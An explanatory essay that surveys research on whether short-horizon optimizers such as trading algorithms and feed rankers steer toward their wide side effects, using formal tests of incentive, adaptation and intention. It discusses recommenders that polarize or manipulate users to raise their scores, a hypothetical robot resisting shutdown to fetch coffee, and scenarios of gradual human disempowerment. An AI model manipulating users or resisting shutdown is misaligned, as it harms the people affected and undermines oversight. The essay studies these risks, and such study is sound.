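# Whether the wide side effects of short-horizon optimizers count as steering toward outcomes

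## What short-horizon optimizers are and how far their effects reach

A short-horizon optimizer is a system chosen or trained to score well on a measure that counts only results arriving soon after each action. Familiar examples are the algorithms that carry out large stock trades and those that pick the next item in a social media or music feed. The trading algorithms work toward a good price this hour, and the feed algorithms toward a click in the next few seconds. Both also have effects well beyond these goals, since trades move market prices and a feed can alter what its users like and believe.

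Researchers disagree about whether the system steers toward those wider changes, in the sense that they are part of why it acts as it does, or merely causes them, the way a truck rattles the windows of the houses it passes. The difference matters in practice because when someone blocks the usual route to a result, the system, or a retrained version of it, will tend to find another route if it was steering toward that result, but not if it was merely causing it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which defines intention for AI systems, that claims about manipulation, responsibility and blame also depend on this distinction.

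### Two examples

Suppose a fund manager gives an algorithm an hour to sell a large block of shares. In *TT-DAC-PS*, Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026) built a learning system for this kind of job and tested it in simulation on data from ten US stocks. The main measure of success is the implementation shortfall, which is the gap between what the block was worth on paper when the manager decided to sell and what the sale brought in. At each step the algorithm observes the time left, the shares left, recent price changes and trading volume, then decides how many shares to sell next. Selling fast pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the unsold shares exposed to market movements for longer.

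This score doesn't measure whether the manager should have sold at all. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) holds that the right benchmark for execution is another schedule for the same order, not the return on the portfolio. The score also leaves out the price after the last share is sold, though the sale may well change that price. Large orders can have lasting effects as well as passing ones, and *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) lists persistent market responses among the things a trading strategy has to account for. If the sale lowers the price, everyone else's shares are worth a little less, and other traders adjust their orders. Once the order is complete, none of this affects the algorithm's inputs or its score.

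The other example is a feed ranker. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a common industry practice of training an algorithm to predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with an item, then displaying the item with the highest chance. In the simplest version, the objective counts only the next click. The ranker observes the user's past clicks and some features of the candidate posts. Its effects are harder to list, but the content it displays can shift users' perceptions and preferences or drive some users away, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) notes. The designers may not want any of these effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of designers who want posts that suit each user's interests, not polarizing posts that make the user's clicks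 more predictable.

Real feeds differ from the next-click ranker to varying degrees, so arguments that fit it don't automatically fit every feed. Some feeds are fairly close to it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes modern recommenders as trained to predict clicks, views and engagement, and the news site PPC Land reports that the ranking code X published in January 2026 orders posts by predicted engagement. Other feeds are designed for longer-term results. Spotify has moved parts of its system to a measure of engagement over 60 days, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a feed whose score uses near-term behavior, such as saves and long clicks, as a stand-in for long-term value.

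### The working vocabulary

The *objective* is the quantity used to judge whether one result is better than another. For the selling algorithm it is shortfall, and for the ranker it is clicks. The *horizon* is how far into the future the objective counts results. The selling algorithm's horizon runs to the end of the order, so one overall score covers many small sales. The ranker's horizon is a single step, and researchers call such a system *myopic*.

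A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *Training* adjusts the policy until it scores well, typically by trying actions or replaying records of past ones, and making the ones that scored better more likely. The policy often then stays fixed until someone retrains it. A *world model* is what the system has learned about how its surroundings behave and how its actions change them. It can be very simple. A ranker's world model may be little more than a set of click probabilities, with no representation of anyone's opinions.

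The *causal footprint* of a system is everything in the world that its actions change, whether or not the system represents it. The footprint includes *side effects*, which are changes that the system causes but that play no part in why it acts as it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. The paper notes that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly give no weight to the others. Side effects are not always harmful, but the paper predicts that they will be harmful on average, because they disturb a state of affairs that people may have arranged to their liking.

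*Outcome-steering* is choosing actions because they lead to a certain outcome, so that the choice would change if they no longer did. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) contrast a firm that sets a price to maximize profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe widened. The rock does reduce the flow of water, but that effect doesn't explain its size. Formal tests of steering are meant to make this contrast exact.

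### Causing, predicting, being scored on and choosing because of

Arguments about wide effects often confuse four relations between a system and an effect. The system can cause the effect, the system can predict it, the effect can raise or lower the system's score, and the system can choose an action because of the effect. The last is outcome-steering, and any of the others can hold without it.

A trading algorithm can affect a price without taking that effect into account. The simplest way to sell a block of shares is to divide it into equal slices and sell one every few minutes, which traders call a time-weighted average price schedule. The schedule pushes the price down, as any large seller would, but it would place the same orders even if its sales had no effect on the price. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) reports that many methods based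 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, model only the direct impact of an order or ignore impact altogether. The paper's own simulations include other traders who react.

In the same way, the ranker can cause an outcome without steering toward it. Suppose it shows a user a series of angry political posts because each had the highest chance of a click, and the user's opinions harden. Each post would still have ranked first if it had no effect on those opinions. As the hardened opinions change what the user clicks on, the ranker will serve different posts, but this doesn't mean it chose the earlier posts in order to harden the user's opinions.

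Predicting a side effect is not enough to make a system steer toward it. Ward and colleagues use the case of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the money were coming to him anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money and only foresees the loss of the car. Similarly, the selling algorithm could have an excellent model of the market that forecasts a depressed price for the rest of the afternoon. Its order ends within the hour and its score doesn't depend on the afternoon, so the forecast changes no trade. An engineer could also give the ranker a model that forecasts each user's politics a month ahead, but the forecast would not affect the ranking as long as the ranker sorts posts by the chance of the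 next click.

A system can cause side effects without predicting them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that a system may observe its side effects fully, partly or not at all. Even a system that observes a side effect may not recognize it as one.

Being scored on an effect is the relation people most easily mistake for steering, because training works on the score. The equal-slice schedule again shows the difference. Analysts count the price drop caused by the schedule's own selling as part of its shortfall, but the schedule keeps selling the same slices.

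The difference between having an effect and aiming at it is subtler for the ranker. Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score improves if its predictions get better, but also if its own choices change users so that they become easier to predict. They call such a change in a learning system's inputs, caused by its own outputs, *auto-induced distributional shift*. There is an incentive to cause this shift because it would raise the score. A myopic learner may still behave as if the incentive did not exist, because its training never connects the post it shows today with the mix of users it has tomorrow. In that case the incentive is *hidden*. The score can still rise as users change, even though the recommender doesn't choose posts in order to change them.

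Quite different policies can also get the same score. In one example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender that maximizes watch time does equally well by matching the user's taste or by showing addictive content, so nobody could tell from its results why it made its choices.

Both examples involve steering, but the clear cases concern immediate outcomes. A learned selling algorithm holds back some of its shares because selling faster would lower the price it gets for them. If it were trained with the same penalty for risk in a market where its sales did not affect the price, it would sell sooner, since waiting would add risk and save nothing. The ranker's choice of post depends on the click in a similar way: if users stopped clicking on posts of that sort, a retrained ranker would show something else. The dispute is over wider effects, such as the afternoon's share price or the user's opinions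 a year later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) requires that the system have both the ability to influence the thing in question and a motive to do so. Wide effects establish the ability, but showing a motive takes separate evidence.

### Short in time, wide in reach

An optimizer's horizon limits how far ahead its objective counts results, but not how many people its actions affect or how long the changes last. A ranker with a one-step horizon may act billions of times, and any opinions it shifts do not shift back when the scoring period ends.

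On large platforms, short horizons and wide reach tend to come together, partly because serving more people shortens the horizon. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a platform serves millions or billions of people, very little time passes between one user's visit and the next. An algorithm that learns only from results available before the next decision will therefore inevitably favor very short-term goals, such as whether someone clicked on an advertisement. Waiting even briefly for a better measure would mean letting an enormous number of decisions go by.

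Lengthening the horizon does not by itself bring the wider world into the score either. Spotify's 60-day measure covers a much longer period than a click does, but the mathematical model that Zhang and colleagues build around it assumes that each user's engagement depends only on what that user was recommended. They acknowledge that this rules out complicated social network effects. If one listener's new habits spread to their friends, that spread is part of the footprint, but the model leaves it out. A designer could also make the score cover more people without lengthening its horizon.

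In markets, one action can affect many people through the price. An algorithm with an hour to sell its shares deals with a handful of buyers at a time, but its sales move the price for everyone who holds or wants the share. Other algorithms can react to that price well within the hour, so the effect can pass through many traders before the original order is complete.

Copying also widens the effects of short-horizon optimizers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) stresses that firms can replicate AI systems for the cost of the computing power, deploy them across the world and run them without rest. Copies of one policy, or separate policies with similar training, will tend to respond to the same signal in the same direction. A thousand selling algorithms that speed up when prices fall push prices down much more than one does, even though each is scored only on its own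 order. The joint effect can be large without any copy having a long horizon or representing the others.

### Three views of the wide effects

On one view, a system steers toward an effect only if the effect helps explain why the system acted as it did, meaning that a different action might have been as good or better if the system could not have influenced that effect. Everitt and colleagues and Ward and colleagues have developed formal tests based on similar ideas.

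Another view also considers the process that produced the system. Training, retraining or a firm's choice among versions may select a policy for its wide effects even if the policy represents none of them. Kenton and colleagues observe that an existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat therefore passes the test of steering only when it is considered together with the process that created it.

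The last view is that wide effects matter whether or not anything aims at them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that a technology can do far-reaching harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose influence without AI systems coordinating to seek power. The essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how humans could go extinct without any single human or automated agency being the cause.

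These positions do not all address the same question. A test of the policy alone and a test of the policy plus its training can give opposite results for the same ranker, so anyone who asks whether "the system" steers has to specify whether it includes the training. Someone who worries about wide effects whether or not they count as steering can accept either result and think it matters little.

They disagree about whether a short horizon removes the incentive to influence the wider world or only hides it until somebody changes the training. They also disagree about the point at which influence on the wider world begins to help determine which action a system selects. This *crossing point* is easy to define but may be hard to detect. They dispute whether the trading and recommendation systems now in use have reached it, and whether a system has to reach it to be dangerous or can do just as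 much damage without reaching it.

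## The view that an effect is steered toward only if it explains the action

On this view, a system steers toward an effect, however large or likely, only if the effect is part of the reason it acts as it does. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robotic surgeon that removes brain tumors. The patient is certain to die without surgery and will probably die even with it. When the surgery fails, it is a cause of the death, and over many operations most patients would die. Yet the robot operates to save the patient, and it would have no reason to operate if the patient would survive without surgery.

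The main argument for the view is that weaker standards count too many effects as steering. A feed ranker changes its users' opinions, but it also changes how much they sleep and how much electricity their phones use. If causing an effect were enough, the ranker would be steering toward all of these. Adding that the effect must be certain or foreseeable rules out little, since the electricity use is both certain and foreseeable. Requiring the effect to explain the choice rules out more. It also yields a testable prediction that if a ranker selects posts because they polarize people, it will select different posts for people whose opinions never move.

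The standard covers the means to a final goal as well as the goal itself. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, in order to fetch coffee, acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off. These steps all count as intended, because the robot would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. If a ranker polarized users as a means to clicks, the polarization would also count as intended, even though nobody included users' opinions in the ranker's score.

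### Causal influence diagrams

The formal tests all start from a diagram of the decision problem. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The system's goal is the user's fitness, which depends on calorie intake and physical activity. Its only information about activity is a step count from a fitness tracker.

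In the diagram, a rectangle marks the decision (the recommended intake), an octagon marks the utility, or score (fitness), and circles mark the other variables (activity and step count). Arrows run from causes to effects. Activity has arrows to step count and fitness, and the recommendation has an arrow to fitness. A dotted arrow from step count to the decision shows that the system has the step count when it decides.

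The drawing shows which variables affect which, but not how much. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, adds this by giving every variable except the decision a function that determines its value from its causes and a hidden random factor. The paper calls the result a structural causal influence model. Because the hidden factors contain all the chance in the model, an analyst can replay the same situation with one thing changed, such as the same user in the same mood seeing a different post. A policy supplies the missing function for the decision, which lets the analyst calculate an expected score. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

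In the tests, the analyst leaves the decision as it is but gives one variable the value it would have had under another decision. X(d) is the value that a variable X would take if the decision were d, and U[X(d)] is the score when X has that value and everything else follows from the actual decision. For the ranker, U[X(d)] could be the chance of a click when the user sees a polarizing post but holds the opinion they would have held after a plain one.

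### One choice with two possible explanations

Suppose that a ranker has two posts to choose from. The polarizing post always polarizes the user and the plain post never does. The user's opinion changes while they take in the post, before they decide whether to click, so everything happens within a one-step horizon. The chance of a click depends on the post and the opinion in one of two ways:

| Post shown | User's opinion | Click chance, Case A | Click chance, Case B |
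|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Unmoved | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain | Polarized | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Polarizing | Unmoved | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Polarizing | Polarized | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both cases the polarizing post gets a click with probability 0.7 and the plain post with probability 0.5, so the ranker shows the polarizing post and the user becomes polarized. In Case A, a user whose opinion hasn't changed finds the polarizing post less appealing than the plain one, and it gets more clicks only because it changes the user's opinion first. In Case B, people click on the polarizing post more whether or not it changes their opinion, and polarization is a side effect. The diagram for Case A has a path from the post through the opinion to the click, while the diagram for Case B has an arrow from the post to the opinion but none from the opinion to the click.

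The platform's click records would look the same in both cases. The polarizing post always polarizes, so the records never include a user who saw it and was unmoved, and the two middle rows of the table never occur. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to separate seeing the post from changing opinion, for instance by finding users whose views the post cannot change.

### The instrumental control incentive

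An early test was too broad. Everitt and colleagues (2019) said that a system has an *intervention incentive* on a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable at will. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. They replaced the intervention incentive with a *control incentive*, which counts only the influence a system has through its own decision. They paired this with a *response incentive*, which concerns the variables that an optimal decision must react to, so the influence runs from the world to the decision.

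*Agent Incentives* calls the control version an *instrumental control incentive*. With the quantifiers that Carey and colleagues spell out, there is such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π, there is a situation c that can arise and an alternative decision d such that

E( U[X(d)] | π, c ) ≠ E( U | π, c ).

E is the expected value. In words, the system makes its best choice, but X takes the value it would have had under some other choice. If this changes the expected score, the best choice was affecting the score partly through X.

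The ranker's best choice is the polarizing post, and the alternative is the plain one. If the ranker shows the polarizing post but the user ends up with the opinion they would have had after the plain one, the chance of a click in Case A falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. In Case B the chance stays at 0.7, so there is no such incentive.

An analyst can rule out some incentives from the diagram alone, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram can have an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the score. The decision can't change X if no path leads from it to X, and changing X can't affect the score if no path leads from X to the score. When the full path exists, some choice of numbers always produces an incentive, for example one that makes each variable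 on the path copy the one before it, so the path shows only that an incentive is possible. If an analyst added an arrow from opinion to clicks in Case B as a precaution, they would need the click probabilities to learn that there is no incentive.

Everitt and colleagues state that their test leaves out side effects. There is no incentive on a variable with no path to the score, even if all optimal policies change it in the same way, as in Case B.

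### Counterfactual adaptation

Kenton and colleagues start from a different question, how to recognize an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and one time in four it slips the wrong way. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the mouse slipped three times in four instead, the two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left.

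To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism*, which is the way the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the system's decision rule. Let R(m, k) be the rule that the system adopts when X has mechanism m and everything else has the mechanisms k. The system shows *counterfactual adaptation* to X if, for some m, m′ and k,

R(m, k) ≠ R(m′, k).

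In words, changing only how X responds to its causes can change what the system does. The system must have a chance to learn about the change, so testing the ranker requires retraining it.

Suppose the polarizing post stops changing anyone's opinion. In Case A, its click probability is now 0.4, against 0.5 for the plain post, so a retrained ranker switches to the plain post. In Case B, its click probability is still 0.7, against 0.5 for the plain post, so the ranker keeps showing it. No other change in how posts affect opinions would alter the choice in Case B, because clicks there don't depend on opinions.

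The same framework separates means from ends. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it found cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position is only a means. Likewise, if opinions no longer affected clicks, the ranker in Case A would stop responding to changes in how posts affect opinions.

Kenton and colleagues describe adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, reasoning that only a system that adapts can be said to be trying to influence a variable in a systematic way. This makes adaptation necessary for steering, but it doesn't follow that a system aims at every variable it adapts to.

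### Intention

The third test comes from work on blame and responsibility. In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined an *intention to influence* a variable, and Ward and colleagues restate and refine their definition using influence diagrams. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would rather not water them if they would grow anyway.

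In symbols, let π be the policy that the system follows and π′ an alternative it could have followed. For a set of variables Y, let Y(π) be the values they take under π. The system intends to influence X if X belongs to a set Y such that

E( U | π ) ≤ E( U[Y(π)] | π′ )

and no smaller part of Y would satisfy the inequality. The right-hand side is the score of the alternative when it gets the effects of π on Y for free. If that makes the alternative at least as good, those effects were the reason to prefer π.

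The definition allows Y to contain several variables because a system can have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list. The condition that Y be as small as possible excludes the mailing list, because the other three effects explain her donation without it.

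In Case A the polarizing post scores 0.7. The plain post scores 0.5 normally and 0.7 if the user is polarized anyway. The effect on opinion therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two posts' scores, and the ranker intends it. In Case B the plain post scores 0.5 even if the user is polarized anyway, so the polarization gives no reason to prefer the other post. The ranker intends the click in both cases.

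Ward and colleagues' final definition also specifies the circumstances in which a system intends an outcome. Suppose that in Case A a user's mood is a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. A polarized user clicks on either post if the number is 7 or less, and an unmoved user clicks on the plain post if it is 5 or less. Polarizing the user then gains a click over showing the plain post only at 6 and 7, so the ranker intends to polarize the user only in those moods. At 3, for example, the user would have clicked on the plain post anyway.

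This refinement solves a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intending one particular outcome, which requires the outcome to be the best one possible under the policy. Ward and colleagues imagine a video recommender that gets a very high score when viewers fall asleep with the app running. On the older account, the only viewing the recommender intends is by people who are asleep, even though it has no influence over whether they fall asleep. With the refinement, it intends people's viewing only when its choice of video made a difference to whether they watched.

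### A price rise that is only a cost

The three tests give the same result in Cases A and B. Their results differ when an effect matters to the choice but counts against it. Suppose a trader can buy an asset for a gain of 10, but the purchase moves the price, which costs the trader 3. Buying yields a net 7 and not trading yields 0, so the trader buys.

For the incentive test, we hold the price at the level it would have had without the trade. The trader still buys but gains 10 instead of 7, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the price. For the intention test, we suppose that the price would rise by the same amount even if the trader did nothing. Not trading would still yield 0, which is less than 7, so the trader does not intend the price rise. Ward and colleagues explain that intention concerns the reasons for choosing a policy, whereas the incentive test covers anything through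 which an optimal policy would "benefit (or suffer)". The incentive test therefore covers the price rise, which reduces the trader's gain.

The diagram alone can't show whether the buyer intends the price rise. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path of arrows as an instrumental control incentive, and the path from purchase to price to profit exists whether the price rise increases or reduces profit.

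Counterfactual adaptation gives the same result as the incentive test. The trader would still buy if the purchase had no effect on the price, but would stay out if the effect cost 12 instead of 3, because buying would then lose 2. The definition includes any change of mechanism that alters the decision, so the trader counts as adapting to price impact even though it doesn't aim to cause it.

An instrumental control incentive on prices is therefore weak evidence that a trading algorithm is trying to move them, because any algorithm that accounts for its own impact on prices will have one if that impact affects its profit. The test is more useful for ruling out steering than for establishing it.

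The intention test also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose the trader can split the purchase into small parts, which reduces the cost of moving the price from 3 to 1 but loses 1 through delay. Splitting yields 8, so the trader now splits the order. Buying all at once would yield 9 if it moved the price no further than splitting does, so the trader splits the order rather than buying at once to keep the price from rising further. But if the alternative is not trading at all, the trader has no intention about the price, since not trading yields 0 whatever the price does. The same applies to learned selling algorithms that hold back shares. They steer the price in the sense that they try to limit their own effect on the market, but they do not aim to disturb it.

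### Does the answer depend on how one draws the diagram?

If the diagram leaves out opinion, Cases A and B become identical, because each contains only a post with a click probability of 0.7 and another with 0.5. Critics can object that the test results then depend as much on the analyst's choice of variables as on the system. Kenton and colleagues partly agree. Their method may classify a variable as a decision, a goal or neither depending on which other variables are in the model, and they call the choice of variables a frame.

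Kenton and colleagues also show, with a puzzle they credit to Paul Christiano, that a plausible diagram can give the wrong answer. Some learning systems consist of a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which acts on those estimates. If the analyst treats only the critic as making a decision, and its goal as accurate prediction, then no path to that goal runs through the state of the world or the reward. The incentive test would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence either one, although in any practical sense it is. A correct diagram treats the actor and the critic as two agents, and a simpler one that combines them into a single agent shows the expected incentives.

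Kenton and colleagues also discuss a proposed fix for polarizing feeds. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding a ranker for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. This is an early form of what researchers now call a path-specific objective. In the diagram, no path leads from the post through the changed opinion to the score. But if engineers train the click model on ordinary records of past behavior, as is common, its predictions will depend on how posts change people. The ranker would then adapt to how people's opinions respond, even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, and suggested training it on posts offered one at a time. Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram looks the same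 whether or not engineers follow this advice. They conclude that an incentive analysis based on a diagram is reliable only when no mechanism apart from the decision rules depends on any other mechanism.

Carey and colleagues also say that the absence of an incentive on a variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose that the polarizing post in Case B works by making people angry, which both produces the click and hardens their opinions. The ranker then has an incentive to make people angry but none to change their opinions, yet it polarizes them as much as a ranker that did so on purpose.

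Defenders of the view have a good answer to the proxy case. The two rankers need different remedies even when they do the same damage. Keeping anger from hardening opinions would end the harm in Case B, but the ranker in Case A would then do better by switching to posts that still polarized people.

The wider objection has more force. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that one can clearly measure and change. Experiments can then settle a disagreement over a diagram, because it becomes a disagreement about causes. That works well for a mouse in a grid or a simulated market. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and nobody has a diagram of those for a year of shifting public opinion. They add that the method doesn't show the relative strength of incentives and works poorly when causal relationships change over time.

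### Outcomes that are certain, or that would have happened anyway

Polarization in Case B is completely certain, and the law does not always excuse certain side effects. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft may not want the passengers to die, but many legal systems would treat the deaths as intended. Ward and colleagues call this *indirect intent* and say that their definition covers only *direct intent*, for which the outcome must be desired. I would separate the two issues in any case:

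 a platform can be to blame for polarization that its ranker doesn't steer toward.

A harder problem arises when an effect would have been enough to justify the choice but wasn't needed. In a version of the example with different numbers, the polarizing post gets a click with probability 0.7 from any user, while the plain post gets one with probability 0.5 from an unmoved user and 0.7 from a polarized one. The ranker still shows the polarizing post. That post scores 0.7 even with the user's opinion held at unmoved, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. If the post stopped polarizing people, the ranker would still choose it, by 0.7 to 0.5. But the ranker passes the intention test, because the plain post would also score 0.7 if it came with a polarized user. The trader's case had the opposite result, with an incentive but no intention.

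If steering means that the choice would change once the action no longer led to the outcome, the ranker isn't steering here, and the intention test gives the wrong answer. The claim that a system steers toward an effect is therefore safest when the system would choose differently without the effect and the effect counts in favor of the choice. Case A meets both conditions. The trader who buys at once meets neither, because they would buy even without the price rise and would be better off without it.

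Ward and colleagues prove that a system never intends an outcome that would occur under every policy open to it. Suppose that a user follows ten feeds, each with its own ranker, that all show polarizing posts, and that any one feed is enough to polarize the user. No single ranker could prevent the polarization, so none of them steers toward it. But if all ten switched to plain posts, the user would not be polarized. The conclusion is reasonable for each ranker, but it does not explain the joint effect, and the tests for a single decision-maker were not designed to explain it.

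### Optimal policies and trained systems

The incentive test describes what all optimal policies have in common, but a trained system may not follow any of them. The test can also miss an effect that a trained system's score depends on. Suppose that in Case A a user whose opinion hasn't changed clicks on the plain post with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. Showing either post is then optimal. A ranker that shows the plain post gains nothing from changing opinions, and an incentive has to hold for every optimal policy, so there is no incentive on opinion. Training might still produce a ranker that shows the polarizing post, which would score only 0.4 without its effect on the user.

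Ward and colleagues try to close this gap with a behavioral version of their test. An experimenter ensures that the outcome will occur anyway and observes whether the actual system changes its behavior, rather than calculating what an ideal system would do. They prove that this version gives the same answer as their main definition if the system always responds optimally to such changes and departs from its default behavior only for a strictly higher score.

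They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later placed the coin in front of it, the system ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did, even though the coin was the goal of the game. A system trained on levels with coins in many places went for the coin, and it stopped running to the end when the coin was close by. An analysis of optimal policies alone would not have predicted the first result.

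The behavioral test is harder to apply to systems that respond to language. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user thought they were having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. The model urged the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that the model had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives.

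Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have identified the purpose of the instructions until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have changed how the model balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. An experiment on a feed could have the same problem, since users who are already polarized may differ from other users in many ways besides their opinions.

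We must also decide whose diagram the test should use. Ward and colleagues' main definition uses one based on the system's own beliefs about the world. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't run over the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

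A simple ranker in Case A resembles Louis in one respect. If its world model contains only the two click probabilities, 0.7 and 0.5, then it can't intend to polarize anyone under the definition based on the system's own beliefs. If the polarizing post stopped polarizing people, retraining would lower its click probability from 0.7 to 0.4, and the ranker would show the other post. The effect on opinion therefore explains which post the ranker shows, but it does so by shaping the training data, and the ranker doesn't represent it.

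## The view that training and selection steer on the system's behalf

The simple ranker in Case A doesn't represent its users' opinions, but its training responds to how the polarizing post changes those opinions. On the second view, this response is steering, and the ranker implements the result much as a thermostat implements its designers' plans.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat passes the adaptation test only when considered together with its designers, and Kenton and colleagues hold that most learned systems likewise pass only together with their training process. Once reinforcement learning ends, a system's policy stays the same whatever its actions bring about, and it would usually change only if someone retrained the system in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but in general not the resulting policy.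 They grant that having to look into a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Their formal treatment separates changes that come before a system settles on its policy from changes that come after. The mouse can learn to go the other way if the ice becomes more slippery and stays that way for many trials, but it can't adapt if the ice changes in a single trial after it has finished learning. A frozen ranker is always in the second situation. If the polarizing post in Case A lost its effect on opinion the day after training ended, the ranker would keep showing the post, and getting fewer clicks, until engineers retrained it.

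How soon a system gets around an obstacle therefore depends on how often someone retrains it. A ranker that learns from new data every night can respond within a day, while one that nobody updates will keep making the old choice long after the reason for it has gone.

### Steering without a steerer

Alex Flint goes further in *The ground of optimization* (2020) and drops the question of which part of a system does the steering. He defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. A crew building a house from a blueprint is an example, because if someone knocks down a few walls, the crew rebuilds them. Bouncing billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

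Flint applies the definition only to whole systems. A tree that loses a branch still grows to its full size, but no part of it optimizes the rest. Daniel Filan raised a puzzle about a person who is working to make money and would fail without a liver. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing.

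A ranker in a company is something like a liver in a body. The engineers, the ranker, the users and the engagement figures together would tend to recover from a disturbance. If a faulty update lowered engagement, the engineers would probably undo it, and if users tired of one kind of post, retraining would favor another. The company is also what Flint calls *retargetable*, meaning that a tiny change can point the system at a different target. Engineers could redirect the company by rewriting the formula for the metric, whereas no tiny change to a ball in a valley will make it roll somewhere else.

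Flint's definition is too broad to settle which effects a system steers toward. Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. The definition also fits Case B, where polarization is only a side effect. If someone talked a user back into moderation, the ranker would show the post again and the user would be polarized again. The system returns to polarized users after every disturbance, even though polarization contributes nothing to clicks. Unlike the adaptation test, Flint's definition doesn't separate this case from Case A. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people feel they know one when they see it.

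### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger and colleagues provide the experimental case for the second view. They divide auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner's outputs change its own later inputs, into two kinds. In *covariate shift* the mix of users changes, as when a news outlet's inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive off moderates. In *concept shift* the same users come to want different things. For example, seeing a false story once makes people more likely to believe it later, and presumably more interested in it. Neither kind is bad in itself. A collision-warning system is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes its future data.

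An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from one that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. Myopic training hides this incentive. A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, because working out which posts drive people away could be too hard, or another behavior could raise the score more.

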